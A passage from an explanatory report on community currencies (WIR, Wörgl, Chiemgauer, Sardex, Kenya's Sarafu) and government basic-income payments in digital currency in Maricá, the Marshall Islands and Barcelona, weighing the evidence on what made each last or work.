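The Brazilian, Kenyan and Philippine authorities were right that consent is not free enough when a scan is the only way to get the money and the money amounts to several days' income. Brazil's ban on payment is a useful test because people could still have their eyes scanned without being paid. World paused scanning there, perhaps to avoid further trouble with the regulator, but perhaps also because it doubted that many people would come.

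World's offer would be easier to defend if people could get the same money without an iris scan. According to Blockworks, World has let some people claim grants with a passport or other government document. If the payment were the same, people with papers could choose between a document check and an iris scan. Those without papers, for whom World is supposed to be most useful, would still have to use the Orb.

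A right to withdraw after signing up is harder to provide. If Rosa collects her grants and then has every trace of her iris deleted, World cannot recognise her when she comes back for a second set. If it keeps enough data to recognise her, she has not fully withdrawn. The project could delete her data and accept some double claims, which would be cheap while a sign-up grant is worth $10 to $14. Double claims would no longer be cheap at a dollar a day, so the conflict between deleting data and preventing fraud gets worse as the payment gets closer to a real basic income.

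## Why did some local currencies last while others closed?

Local currencies are much older than cryptocurrencies, and a few have lasted for decades. Swiss businesses have traded in WIR since 1934, whereas Auroracoin lost almost all its value within a year. But most local currencies are short-lived too. According to *Community Currencies as Crisis Response* (2022), people have started thousands of them since the 1980s, and even the more successful ones tend to grow to a certain size and then stagnate or collapse, while new ones start elsewhere.

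### Why would a shop accept local money?

The simplest design is a note that people buy with national money. A customer in Bristol could exchange £100 for 100 Bristol pounds, and the organisers kept the £100 in reserve. Shops could choose whether to accept the notes, and those that did could spend them at other local businesses or exchange them for sterling. The Chiemgauer, which a teacher and some pupils started in Bavaria in 2003, works in much the same way, except that a business pays a 5% fee to get euros back. If a bakery converts 1,000 Chiemgauer, it gets €950, local charities get €30 and the organisers get €20. The fee gives the bakery a reason to look for a flour supplier who takes Chiemgauer.

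Mutual credit needs no reserve, because members go into debt to the network when they buy and repay it by selling to other members. Sardex, which began in Sardinia in 2009, works this way. If a hotel pays a roofer 2,000 Sardex, each worth one euro, the hotel's balance falls from zero to −2,000 and the roofer's rises from zero to 2,000. If the roofer then spends the credit at a printer's, and the printer spends it on a staff party at the hotel, all three balances return to zero. Members cannot exchange their credit for euros, so firms accept it only if they expect to find something to buy with it. The company behind Sardex employs brokers to help them find things to buy.

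WIR is also mainly for businesses, but a bank creates the currency by lending it to members, usually against property. A builder who owes WIR needs to earn some to repay the loan, which gives them a reason to accept it from customers.

Community groups can also issue vouchers for something they will provide themselves. Grassroots Economics' *Red Cross' Impact Continues Post Cash* describes a farming group at Miyani, near the Kenyan coast, that paid people for collective farm work with vouchers for milling maize, which only the group had to honour. Shops, schools and hair salons began to accept the vouchers too, presumably because everybody there needs maize flour.

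Ithaca HOURS launched in 1991. Its organisers gave notes to people who advertised in a local directory and agreed to accept the currency. One HOUR was worth $10, roughly an hour's local pay.

| Currency | Dates | Exchange for national money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wörgl's notes | 1932–33 | Yes, for a 2% fee | Austria's central bank stopped them |
| WIR | Since 1934 | No | 1.43 billion francs of trade in 2013 |
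| Ithaca HOURS | From 1991 | No | Faded after the founder left town in the 2000s |
| Chiemgauer | Since 2003 | Yes, for a 5% fee | Several million euros of trade a year at its height |
| Sardex | Since 2009 | No | Tens of millions of euros of trade a year by the late 2010s |
| Sarafu, Kenya | Since 2010 | Only in limited amounts | $2.8 million of trade in 2020–21, then a redesign |
| Bristol Pound | 2012–21 | Yes | Closed when funding ran short |

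It is unclear how much trade the Chiemgauer and Sardex carry in 2026.

### WIR in recessions

*Community Currencies as Crisis Response* reports that WIR had 50,000 member businesses in 2013, or 17% of all Swiss firms. Their trade of 1.43 billion francs averaged 28,600 francs each, a useful but small part of most firms' sales. The article also puts this trade at between 1% and 2% of Swiss GDP. That must be a mistake, because GDP was about 650 billion francs, which makes the share only 0.2%.

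The best-known research on WIR is by the economist James Stodder, partly with Bernard Lietaer, a long-time advocate of complementary currencies. They studied 65 years of records and found that WIR use is countercyclical, rising when the economy is weak. In a recession, bank loans and cash are harder to get, and a plumber may accept WIR rather than lose the job. When credit is easy again, firms go back to francs.

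The finding is plausible, and it would explain why members value the system. *Community Currencies as Crisis Response* claims that WIR steadies the whole Swiss economy, which is much less clear. If trade in WIR rose by a quarter in a recession, it would add about 360 million francs of sales, which is less than 0.06% of GDP even if firms would otherwise have made none of those sales.

### Wörgl's fourteen months

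One of the best-known local currencies lasted from July 1932 to September 1933. Wörgl, an Austrian town of about 4,000 people, had high unemployment and many residents behind on their taxes. Its mayor, Michael Unterguggenberger, paid for public works partly with notes that the town printed and backed with schillings in a local bank. Whoever held a note at the end of the month had to buy a stamp for 1% of its value, a holding charge known as demurrage. Shops took the notes partly because the town accepted them for taxes.

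Residents paid off overdue taxes, and the town spent the money on more public works. Supporters have cited the fall in local unemployment ever since. The Austrian central bank, which had the sole right to issue money, forced the town to stop issuing its currency.

The evidence for Wörgl's success is weak. It comes from one town over little more than a year, and the public works would have created jobs even if the town had paid for them in schillings. The notes may have circulated quickly because of the stamps, or because people were short of schillings or had old tax bills to pay. The effect might have faded by itself, since residents could pay off their arrears only once, but the ban made it impossible to find out.

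### How Sarafu moved from paper to a blockchain

Sarafu, Swahili for "currency", is much better documented. Grassroots Economics, a Kenyan nonprofit founded by Will Ruddick, has run local vouchers under several names since 2010. *Affordances of Digital and Blockchain-Based Community Currencies* (Evite, 2025) traces how they changed. Paper vouchers were expensive to print securely, wore out, and were easy to leave at home. Members also had to renew them with stamps, which Grassroots Economics used to collect a holding charge.

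The vouchers then moved to mobile phones. Users pay through text menus, which work on basic phones without the internet and are familiar to most Kenyans from M-Pesa, the country's main mobile-money service. Grassroots Economics has changed the system that keeps the records four times. It used an ordinary database from 2016, a blockchain from 2018 and a cheaper blockchain from 2020. It ran its own ledger when the second blockchain began charging fees, then moved to Celo in 2023.

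For much of this time, the blockchain mattered less than the history suggests. According to *Sarafu Community Inclusion Currency 2020–2021* (Mattsson, Criscione and Ruddick, 2022), a central database recorded every payment from January 2020 to June 2021, and Grassroots Economics copied most of them to a blockchain as a backup. Staff could create or remove money and correct mistakes. Over the period, they issued 36 million Sarafu and destroyed 17 million. One Sarafu was worth roughly one Kenyan shilling, or a little under a US cent, but most people could not exchange it for shillings.

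New users at first received 400 Sarafu, and later 50. People who confirmed their details with staff or traded with a newcomer earned bonuses, and active users earned weekly rewards. From December 2020, everyone who had made at least one payment in the previous week received the same amount, which settled at 30 Sarafu, about 28 cents. This was close to a basic income with a very light work requirement.

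### Did the pandemic make people use it?

Twelve local currencies merged into one, Sarafu, in January 2020. Accounts then rose from 8,354 to about 55,000 by June 2021. From April 2020, monthly payments were almost ten times as high as in February, but they had fallen most of the way back by June 2021.

Mattsson, Luedtke and Takes (2022), in *Inverse estimation of the transfer velocity of money*, traced how long people held Sarafu before spending it. The Kenyan Red Cross began promoting Sarafu in Mukuru, a Nairobi slum, in April 2020. Until July, each unit in active use in the city changed hands more than three times a week. In an April survey, 81% of people in the city's informal settlements had lost some or all of their income. Spending slowed as restrictions ended and the economy recovered. The researchers conclude that people turned to Sarafu when shillings were scarce, much as Swiss firms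 turn to WIR.

Donors' money is a rival explanation. From January to July 2020, savings groups that traded enough could sell up to half of their Sarafu for shillings provided by donors. They sold 6.2 million Sarafu, worth about $58,000. That was only about 2% of the value of ordinary payments, but the chance to qualify gave groups a reason to trade as much as possible. Weekly rewards also depended on how much people traded.

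The timing fits both explanations. Payments in Nairobi peaked in July 2020, when restrictions eased and the cash exchange ended. The amount of Sarafu in active use there began to fall in January 2021, when schools fully reopened and just after donors stopped sending aid through it.

Kiaka, Oloko and colleagues (2024) found in *Gaming the System* that recipients had learned to turn Sarafu into donor-funded shillings and got around the conversion rules, individually and in groups. The researchers see this as people skilfully pursuing their own interests, which is fair. But it makes the payment records harder to interpret, because some of the trade may have taken place only to qualify for cash.

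The best evidence that need mattered comes from Kinango, a poor rural area where people had used local currencies for years. Payments there tripled between February and April 2020 without a new Red Cross campaign. Savings groups in Kinango could sell Sarafu for cash, but they had been able to since January. When the Red Cross introduced Sarafu in part of Mombasa in early 2021, payments rose much less than in Nairobi. By then the worst of the disruption was over, the cash exchange had ended and newcomers received less.

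### Who traded with whom

Mattsson, Criscione and Takes (2022) also studied the same records in *Circulation of a digital community currency*, looking for groups of accounts within which money tended to stay. Five large groups contained 99.7% of all the trade, and four of them each matched a single area. In the smaller clusters within these groups, the average user could trade with about 2,000 others, two-thirds of whom did a different kind of work. The Berlin shops in the Circles pilot lacked that variety.

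Savings groups, known locally as chamas, were the most important accounts. They usually have 15 to 30 members who pool and lend money. Women and early users also tended to be central, while farmers were less central than food sellers and shopkeepers.

The researchers found far more short payment loops than chance would produce, such as a food seller paying a driver, who pays a shopkeeper, who buys from the food seller. Earlier research also found that short loops became more common in Sardex over two years. Loops can keep a currency circulating without new money because they return it to where it started.

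But Grassroots Economics probably produced some of this pattern itself. In 2020 it paid users larger weekly rewards if their trading partners also traded with one another, forming triangles. Savings groups may also have been central partly because aid flowed through them.

### A trial of free payments

From 20 November to 4 December 2020, Grassroots Economics sent 400 Sarafu a week to 389 randomly chosen active users in Nairobi, while 402 similar users received nothing extra. Each recipient got about $11 in total, which *Community Currencies as Crisis Response* reports as $30 after adjusting for lower Kenyan prices. In the article's main results, recipients' monthly income in Sarafu was $23 higher than the other group's two months later, and they had spent $28 more on food and water.

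These headline figures are misleading because the statistical model includes a separate term for women, so the figures are the effects on men. Men's balances rose by $93.51 and women's by about $8. Women's income and spending in Sarafu fell relative to the comparison group. Most of the differences between men and women were not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the payments harmed women.

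The men's gains are also suspiciously large. The 186 men gained an average of $93.51, or about $17,400 in total, but all 389 recipients together received only about $11,400. The rest must have come from other users or from Grassroots Economics' regular rewards, and a few very active traders could account for much of it.

The article also calculates that each dollar sent led recipients to spend $8.28 and the comparison group to spend $6.69. It attributes the comparison group's spending to benefits spreading through the community. A simpler explanation is that both groups were already active users and would have spent much of this anyway.

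The trial could not measure spending in shillings. Someone who bought $28 more food with Sarafu may have bought $28 less with shillings, which would still help them but would not mean they ate better.

### The return to small groups

Grassroots Economics had intended the single currency as a stopgap. In the next version, each group or business issued its own voucher, with one unit worth ten shillings of the issuer's products. Ruddick (2023), in *Sarafu Network Community Asset Vouchers, 2022-2023*, counts about 20,000 users over roughly 15 months, including some in Cameroon and South Africa.

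Evite spent two months in 2024 in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, and found that people had come to use the vouchers to keep track of shared work. Under a custom called *mweria*, group members take turns working on one another's farms. Of the 74 groups in the network, 72 had done this at least once.

In one group, every member started with 400 vouchers. If Grace pays ten people 20 each to work on her farm, her balance falls to 200. She gets back to 400 by earning 20 on each of the other ten farms. Members with fewer than 400 owe work, and members with more are owed work. Before the round ends, members with too many vouchers buy goods from the others, and members with too few promise to bring something to sell. Sometimes the group's common fund pays off a member's debt. The group then holds a party, called a Jubilee, and starts again.

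Members who sold goods to one another usually wanted at least half the price in shillings. Members also relied on other people to pay by phone. In the Miyani group, 12 of the 27 members had a SIM card but no phone, so they borrowed one to make payments. Some older members had to say their PIN aloud to whoever was helping them. Fellow members could help reset a forgotten PIN because they met regularly and knew one another.

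The study covers only two groups, chosen partly because they were easy to reach. Evite was staying in accommodation provided by Grassroots Economics, which she acknowledges may have influenced her. The study describes what people can do with the vouchers but does not measure whether they are better off.

Members can also swap their vouchers through a "commitment pool", a smart contract that holds several groups' vouchers and some dollar-linked tokens. One group, Kiriba, exchanged vouchers for dollar tokens, changed the tokens into shillings and bought seeds for its members. The dollar tokens came from Grassroots Economics.

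In *Regenerative Bonds* (2026), Ruddick, Cahana and Shael studied 73 of these pools. For every 100 shillings' worth of vouchers that people took out of a pool, they later returned 88 shillings' worth. For dollar tokens and other cash-like money, they returned only 24. The records do not show why, but the obvious reason is that vouchers are useful mainly within the group, while cash can buy things elsewhere. All the withdrawals in this calculation came to only 89,211 shillings, or less than $1,000.

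### Does a charge on balances make people spend?

Sarafu's records are unusually good evidence on demurrage because they show how long people held their money. According to the study of holding times, about 56% of all Sarafu was effectively idle, and people spent the rest after an average of ten days.

Over two days in October 2020, Grassroots Economics removed 26.7% of all Sarafu, mostly from inactive accounts. This was far more than a normal holding charge. About 90% of the money it took had never been spent. Staff had announced the plan beforehand, so people could spend their balances first. Mattsson and colleagues found no visible change in how fast people in Nairobi spent or how much money was in use there.

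In Kinango, people spent more of their old Sarafu in the weeks before the removal. The researchers think seasonal food shortages are a more likely cause than the announcement, though they cannot rule the announcement out. The shortages are not a very convincing explanation either, because food insecurity in the area usually peaks between April and June.

The regular charge began in February 2021, at 2% a month, or about 21% a year. Nobody seems to have isolated its effect. Spending in Nairobi was slower in early 2021 than in 2020, though the recovery and the end of donor payments could easily explain that.

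Demurrage might do little because it can affect only people who are deliberately saving, and few people would save in a currency that they can spend only nearby. Somebody who spends money after ten days loses about 0.7 Sarafu out of every 100, which is too little to notice, and somebody who has forgotten about the account doesn't notice the charge at all. WIR also had a holding charge in its early years, but dropped it by the early 1950s and has lasted for decades without one.

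Demurrage can still raise money. In the current version of Sarafu, the software sends the charge to the group's common fund. Demurrage can also limit the money supply when a scheme keeps issuing more, as the 7% annual charge in Circles does.

### A simulated basic income that expires

Yamada (2026), in *Universal Basic Income with Time-Decaying Currency*, simulated a government that pays everybody a basic income in money that loses value over time. People cannot save this money or exchange it for ordinary money, and employers pay wages only in ordinary money. Each simulated person repeatedly chooses between essential work, which is unpleasant but better paid, other work, and no work. They pick whichever gives the highest score:

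score = u(C) + β × u(S) − α × L − penalty

C is the necessities a person can buy, S is the ordinary money they have left over, and L is how unpleasant the job is. The function u gives each extra dollar less weight than the last. β is how much people value savings, α is how much a particular person dislikes work, and the penalty applies to anyone who cannot afford all their necessities.

The share of necessities that people could buy with the expiring money mattered more than the size of the payment. When this share was low, essential work continued normally at every payment level. When it rose above a threshold, the number of people doing essential work fell sharply. Even below the threshold, a higher share meant more people were out of work on average.

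The likely reason is that people can use the expiring money for only a share of their purchases, which limits how much of a payment they can spend. Suppose a person needs $1,000 a month and can buy 30% of it with the expiring money. A payment of $300 covers that share, and a payment of $600 buys no more because the other $300 expires unspent.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Wages are fixed, so employers cannot raise them when essential workers leave, as real employers would. The simulated people also work only for pay, while members of *mweria* groups work for one another partly out of custom. Yamada concludes that the system would weaken people's skills in the long run, but the model includes only whether people work, not their skills.

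The simulation also provides little evidence about demurrage itself. The reported results show the effect of changing the size of the payment and the share of necessities it can buy, but not of changing how quickly the money loses value, and they include no comparison with a basic income in ordinary money. A voucher that never expired but that people couldn't save or exchange might have much the same effect.

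### Which explanations of survival hold up?

A shortage of national money explains why people start using local currencies better than it explains why they keep using them. WIR, Wörgl's notes and Sarafu all grew when national money was hard to get. Sarafu's trade fell quickly once conditions improved, but WIR has lasted through many booms, so it must offer its members something besides a substitute for scarce money.

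Trust between members probably helps a currency last. *Imitation and Heterogeneity Shape the Resilience of Community Currency Networks* (2025) attributes Sardex's success largely to trust and mutual dealings between its members. That trust may have come from the trade itself, since firms that trade for years learn to trust one another. In Kinango, where people already knew the currency, just over half of the Sarafu was in active use on average, compared with about a third in Nairobi. But Nairobi had twice as much trade, so a new community can take up a currency quickly if it has a strong enough reason. Ithaca HOURS faded even though it also relied on neighbours who knew one another.

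Convertibility into national money did not determine whether a local currency lasted. People could exchange both Bristol pounds and Chiemgauer, but only the Chiemgauer survived. They could not exchange WIR or Ithaca HOURS, and of those two only WIR survived. Convertibility makes a currency easier to accept, but it also encourages people to cash out, as Sarafu's savings groups and the Berlin shops did.

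A debt that people can settle with the currency seems to matter more. Businesses that have borrowed WIR need to earn it, and *mweria* members need vouchers to show they have done their share of the work. Taxes can work the same way, as in Wörgl, but only if people prefer to pay them in the local money. Bristol's council accepted Bristol pounds for local taxes, but residents could pay just as easily in sterling, so few needed the local currency.

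Somebody also has to run the currency, and difficulty sustaining that work may be the most common reason for failure. Bristol's organisers relied on grants, and when the funding ran short they closed the digital accounts in 2020 and withdrew the notes in 2021. Ithaca HOURS declined after its founder, Paul Glover, moved away. Falling use of cash hurt both currencies because carrying a separate set of notes became less convenient. Volunteers have kept Ğ1 running for years with very little money, though at a small scale.

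WIR has the most secure funding because it is a bank and earns income from its loans. The Chiemgauer's conversion fee raises little. If businesses convert €1 million in a year, the organisers receive €20,000, less than one full-time salary. A government can pay to run a currency from its budget, as the Brazilian city of Maricá does.

Grassroots Economics earns dollar tokens by helping to run the Celo blockchain, and uses some of them to cover users' transaction fees. Ruddick and colleagues now propose funding the pools with bonds, which a government or development agency would issue and have to repay. In their simulations, the pools could return enough cash to cover the repayments if borrowing and interest were low enough. But the simulations leave out most of the cost of running the system, including staff.

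## What happened when governments paid basic income in digital currency?

About 93,000 people in Maricá, a Brazilian city an hour from Rio de Janeiro, receive a monthly income in a local digital currency called the mumbuca. In the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of some 42,000 people, resident citizens have received a quarterly payment since November 2025, and a few have taken it as a blockchain token. Barcelona paid part of a welfare benefit in its own digital currency during a two-year trial. Public money backed every unit, so none of these governments needed speculators or donors to give its currency value.

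### How Maricá pays people in mumbucas

Maricá funds the basic income with oil royalties, its share of revenue from offshore oil and gas fields. The city backs every mumbuca with one Brazilian real, and recipients can spend it only in Maricá, according to *Policy Implications of the Maricá Basic Income Evaluation* by the Jain Family Institute, a New York nonprofit that studied the programme with a Brazilian university. Recipients must have lived in the city for three years, be on the Cadastro Único (Brazil's national register for social benefits), and belong to a household earning no more than three times the monthly minimum wage.

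The income limit means this is not strictly a basic income, but the limit is high enough for the programme to reach about 47% of residents, according to *Programas municipais de transferência de renda com moeda social* (Freitas, Gama and Mendes). When the programme covered about a quarter of residents, *A Proteção Social nos Municípios Brasileiros* (Cruz, 2021) gave the programme's main goal as universal coverage by 2022.

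The *Plano de Trabalho*, the Prefeitura de Maricá's work plan for running the currency, describes the payment process. At least 48 hours before a payment, the city sends a list of recipients and the money to pay them to Banco Mumbuca, a nonprofit association founded in 2017. The bank credits each person's digital account, and the person pays in shops by card or phone. The shop receives the mumbucas at once and can spend them at other shops or move them to its ordinary bank account through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system.

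Shops in Maricá can cash out, as the Berlin shops in the Circles pilot could, but in Maricá the city provides one real for every mumbuca before anyone spends it. It is unclear how many mumbucas the shops spend again locally rather than exchange for reais straight away.

In 2019 the payment was R$130 a month, which Optimist Daily (2019) valued at about $64 after allowing for Brazil's lower prices. From September 2021 to April 2022, recipients got between $57 and $127 a month, probably also adjusted for prices. The amount varied because the city raised payments during the pandemic and again after floods in 2022. At the end of 2022 the city was paying R$200 a month to about 42,400 people. The number of recipients more than doubled after an expansion in 2023.

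Running the currency takes a lot of people. The plan budgets for five branches and 69 staff, including 30 who help customers at the branches and visit them at home. The bank would cost R$21.4 million a year, R$9.8 million of it for the software platform. If 93,000 people each receive R$200 a month, the payments come to R$223 million a year, so the bank adds nearly 10% to the cost. The true percentage could be lower, because the bank also pays out housing aid and other benefits. It could also be higher, because the plan's monthly rate for the platform adds up to twice its listed annual amount.

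### Did the income make people better off?

Interviewers surveyed people in person between September 2021 and April 2022. The institute counts 5,182 respondents, 2,756 of them recipients, although it also describes the survey as covering "more than 3,000" people. The researchers could not choose at random who got the money, so they matched each recipient household with a similar household that received no payment and compared the two groups.

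Recipient households had $104 (9%) more income than the others. They spent 5% more, although spending per person was no higher. The gains were larger for households headed by women and households with children. Recipients' children also seemed to spend more time on schoolwork and see a doctor more often, but that result did not hold under stricter statistical tests.

The extra $104 is much less than the households received in payments. According to the Jain Family Institute's *New Release*, their income from other sources was $79 lower than the comparison group's, so the payments must have added about $183, and lower earnings offset 43% of that. Recipients' labour income was 17% lower, yet they worked nearly as many hours. The institute suggests that some recipients moved to jobs they liked better for less pay.

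That is possible, but the matching could also explain the result, because it accounts only for differences that the researchers recorded. Some people who looked like recipients on paper might have gone without the payment because they had moved to Maricá within the past three years, and people who move there for a job may well earn more than long-standing residents with the same schooling. In that case, recipients would have been in worse-paid work all along, and the basic income would have raised their total income by more than 9%. The bias could also run the other way if the people who managed to register were better organised than those who did not. The pandemic adds to the uncertainty, because staying at home was unusually attractive and the payments were unusually high.

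The evaluation also cannot show whether paying in mumbucas was itself beneficial, since every recipient was paid that way. The institute notes that being unable to shop elsewhere may be a disadvantage for recipients. Other studies found that formal employment grew faster in Maricá than in similar places. The city would like to attribute this to money staying in town, but Maricá was spending its oil money on many things, including free buses, and any of them could have created jobs.

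### The Marshall Islands' quarterly payment

The Marshall Islands government launched a basic income called Enra on 26 November 2025. It pays every citizen living in the country, including children, regardless of income. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States set up under the Compact of Free Association, a treaty between the two countries, partly to compensate for decades of American nuclear testing.

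| Payment | People paid | Amount each |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 33,119 | $201.92 |
| March 2026 | 40,610 | About $160 |
| May 2026 | Just under 41,000 | $200 |
| August 2026 | 40,714 | $215.85 |

The March payment fell because 7,500 more people had registered to share the fixed $6.6 million a quarter that the trust fund provided. Johnson reports in *Enra payments were made at the ECC Gym on March 27* that the World Bank then added $1.6 million a quarter to restore the original amount. The August figure comes from the Marshall Islands Journal's *Enra payment distributed*. Each person received about $780 over the year.

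GoodDollar tried to fund a basic income from the yield on a reserve, and the Marshall Islands does the same with a much larger one. *Trust Fund Committee Approves Fiscal Year 2027 Individual Support Distribution* (2026), from the Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of the Marshall Islands, puts the account that pays for Enra at $1.03 billion. That is about $25,000 per recipient, whereas GoodDollar's supporters had deposited less than two dollars per member. The committee approved $32.5 million for the year from October 2026, about 3% of the account, while the fund has earned an average of 7.5% a year since it began. But the fund can also lose value, and it fell by about 15% in fiscal 2022.

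The same announcement sets aside $300,000 for administration and $200,000 for auditing, together 1.5% of the total. This is much cheaper than Maricá's bank, but the Marshallese government makes only four payments a year and mostly uses banks that already exist.

The social security administration keeps the register. Its main difficulty has been finding out who still lives in the country, since many Marshallese move to the United States. In May 2026 it used new software to compare the list with immigration records and removed about 410 people who had been away for more than 90 days. Students abroad, diplomats and medical patients are exempt. Because the total is fixed at $8.2 million, the removals raise the payment for everyone else by about two dollars. The check requires records of who crosses the border, which neither face scans nor a web of trust can provide.

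### Who used the blockchain wallet?

Recipients can choose a bank deposit, a paper cheque or a phone wallet called Lomalo. The wallet holds USDM1, a token on the Stellar blockchain. Legally, USDM1 is a government bond in US dollars, and short-term US Treasury bills back it in full. According to the International Monetary Fund's yearly review of the economy, *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), holders earn interest as extra USDM1. The rate is the yield on the bills, minus costs and a margin that the government keeps. If the bills yield 4% and the deductions take one percentage point, $200 earns $6 in a year, compared with $4 in a savings account at the Bank of Marshall Islands.

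The Marshall Islands has a stronger case for paying people through a digital wallet than almost anywhere else. Its people live on 24 atolls and single islands scattered across a vast area of ocean, and many have no bank nearby. The Stellar Development Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the Stellar blockchain, gave a multimillion-dollar grant to develop USDM1. The foundation's *World’s First OnChain Disbursement of Universal Basic Income* quotes a founder of Crossmint, the company behind the wallet's technology, as saying that families who used to wait weeks for cheques or cash could now get paid in seconds.

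Hardly anyone in the Marshall Islands chose to be paid through the digital wallet. In the first round, about 60% of the payments went to bank accounts and the rest went out as cheques, while about 12 people signed up for the wallet, according to a Guardian report republished by PINA, a Pacific news agency. Those 12 weren't paid through the wallet either, because the company had been late in setting people up, Bryan Edejer, who heads the social security administration, explained in Johnson's *New digital currency used in the Marshall Islands*. For the March payment, the administration expected to pay about 100 people through the wallet, or one in 400.

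Johnson reports in *Marshall Islands digital currency debuts this month in limited form* that the trust fund's rules allow only bank deposits and paper cheques, so the administration wrote each of those 100 people a cheque, voided it, kept a copy for the auditors and converted the amount to USDM1. The finance minister, David Paul, had asked the United States to change the rule. Recipients could send the tokens to one another or spend them at a few businesses testing the system. They could not yet exchange them for dollars, although this was among the features users requested most often.

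Paying 100 people $780 a year costs $78,000, so even a $2 million grant would have covered their basic income for 25 years. The comparison is a little unfair because the grant paid for a token with other uses, and more people may start using the wallet. It is unclear how many people used it later in 2026. Payment into bank accounts did grow. Far fewer people collected cheques in August than in earlier rounds, and the administration finished handing them out in three days.

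On 2 December 2026 the government announced that USDM1's registration with the US securities regulator had taken effect. FinWave Japan's *マーシャル諸島、利付の米国債担保オンチェーン国債USDM1のSEC登録が有効と発表* (2026) reports that trading firms have used the token as collateral for short-term loans and that the Bank of Guam, one of the three banks in the country, accepts it. If recipients can deposit USDM1 in an ordinary bank account, the wallet will be much more useful to them.

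### What the IMF warned about

The IMF objected to both the basic income and the token, for different reasons. It put the cost of Enra at 8.1% of GDP in the first full year and recommended replacing it with payments to the people most in need. It feared that so much new spending would raise prices, discourage some people from working and use up money that the islands need for investment, including protection against rising seas.

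The government replied that $800 a year would not persuade many people to stop working, and that it lacked the staff to spend the fund on big investment projects. It also argued that targeting would not shrink the programme much, which is plausible in a country with high living costs and little paid work. A means test would also need reliable records of people's incomes, which take work to collect where many people fish or grow their own food.

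The IMF advised against selling USDM1 worldwide. If many investors wanted their money back at once, perhaps after a cyberattack, the government might have to sell Treasury bills at a loss and make up the difference. The IMF also said officials had not studied how criminals might misuse the token and did not have the skills to supervise it. These risks matter because only one local bank still has a relationship with an American bank, and trade and money sent home by relatives depend on it. The government considered the risks manageable and went ahead. An earlier plan for a national cryptocurrency, the SOV, had stalled after similar IMF warnings.

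The IMF was also sceptical about the benefits. The token's promoters projected that it could earn the government $8.5 million a year if it won 1% of the world market for dollar-linked tokens and Treasury bills yielded 5%. The average yield over the past 20 years was about 1.5%, which would leave little to share between the government and the holders. The IMF also doubted that the wallet would do much for people on the outer atolls, where solar power is unreliable and internet connections are patchy. The low take-up so far supports that doubt, although the missing cash-out feature and the shortage of shops would have put people off even with reliable internet.

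Nobody has yet measured how Enra affects its recipients. In *Beyond Cash*, an article for the United Nations Development Programme, Nematova and Ryu note that the published figures show how many people were paid, not whether they ate better, felt less financial stress or decided against emigrating. They add that the same $200 may be worth less on a remote atoll than in the capital.

### Barcelona's local currency

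Barcelona's B-MINCOME trial paid 952 households in ten neighbourhoods around the Besòs river an average of about €480 a month for two years, according to URBACT, a European programme for cities. The city paid some recipients a quarter of their benefit in the REC, or Real Economy Currency, which people spent through an app at participating local businesses. Barcelona City Council's *The REC currency is launched in the Besòs hub to boost commerce* reports that 315 recipients got €42,590 worth in the first month, which works out to about €135 each.

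The city wanted to keep the money in the neighbourhood. Researchers tested this with LM3, which adds up the first three rounds of spending and divides by the first. If a family gets €100, spends €70 of it locally, and the shops spend €20 of that locally, LM3 is (100 + 70 + 20) ÷ 100, or 1.9. *The local multiplier of income support paid in a complementary currency*, a study in the journal *Urban Studies*, compared paying the benefit in euros and in RECs and found that the local currency could increase the effect on the area. The promoters claim a rise of 54% in the first year, according to the P2P Foundation's *REC Real Economy Currency in Besos*.

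Some increase is almost guaranteed, since families could spend RECs only at local businesses. A family that already spent €135 a month in neighbourhood shops could pay for the same shopping in RECs and spend the euros it saved at a supermarket across town. The RECs would then have a high LM3 score even though local shops sold no more than before. Another reason for caution is that Novact, the association that developed the currency, was also in charge of evaluating it.

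As far as is known, Barcelona did not make the REC a permanent way of paying benefits, but it kept using the currency for promotions. Barcelona Activa's *The Barcelona City Council promotes the REC currency with a rewards campaign* (2020) announced a 15% bonus on purchases, and in 2022 the city put €200,000 into a version for spending on culture. Shoppers presumably needed an incentive to use the REC because they could pay in euros instead.

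### What a state adds

| | Maricá | Marshall Islands | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | National benefits register plus proof of residence | Citizens, checked against travel records | Existing benefit recipients |
| Source of money | Oil royalties | Trust fund, with a World Bank supplement in 2026 | City budget and European project |
| Where people can spend it | Shops in the city | Anywhere, or a few shops if paid in USDM1 | Participating shops in ten neighbourhoods |
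| Legal basis | Municipal laws of 2015 and 2019 | Treaty and trust fund agreement | Rules of a temporary trial |
| Share of recipients paid in digital currency | All | About 0.25% in March 2026 | About a third at launch |
| Blockchain | None mentioned in the city's plan | Stellar | Yes, according to its promoters |

Software was useful in all three places. It credited accounts, moved shops' takings to their banks and identified people who had left the country. Ordinary databases can do all of this, and Maricá, which has by far the largest digital programme, seems to use one. Nobody has compared a blockchain with an ordinary database for paying the same benefit. The Barcelona study compared RECs with euros, so it would have measured the same thing if the city had kept the balances in a spreadsheet. In the Marshall Islands, the blockchain added a step to the payment because the rules still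 required a cheque.

A state's biggest contributions were the money and the register, which the private schemes found hardest to provide. Its legal powers helped too. When Maricá tightened the residence rule in 2019, the new law let existing recipients keep the income even if they had not lived there long enough. GoodDollar's holders had no comparable right when the project froze its reserve. USDM1's holders can enforce repayment under New York law, but this protects tokens they already have and does not entitle them to next quarter's payment. It is also unclear how the 410 people the Marshallese government took off its list could challenge the decision.

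These government programmes depend on politicians. Maricá's city hall both funds the programme and controls the currency, so a new mayor with other priorities could change either. Enra depends on two governments, because a joint committee of Americans and Marshallese has to approve the money every year. The Marianas Business Journal reported that the funding had been available for a year before the programme began but had been difficult to obtain. President Hilda Heine said only that she was "hopeful" the payments would continue for as long as the trust fund stayed strong, according to Marianas Variety's *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’*. Recipients of the private schemes depended instead on token buyers, who were less reliable.

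Government schemes also exclude people. About a third of the Marshallese population has reportedly moved to the United States since 2011, and these emigrants get nothing, although the fund partly compensates for damage to their families' islands. Foreigners living in the Marshall Islands get nothing either. A family that moves to Maricá has to wait three years, and may need the money most in the first. World or GoodDollar would accept any of these people immediately, but would pay them only a few cents a day, far less than the $800 a year paid in the Marshall Islands.

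Residence rules are hard to avoid when the money is limited. If Maricá paid newcomers from their first day, people from poorer towns nearby would have a good reason to move there, and the same royalties would be divided among more residents. A mild version of this happened in the Marshall Islands, where registrations rose by 23% in four months and the payment fell by a fifth.

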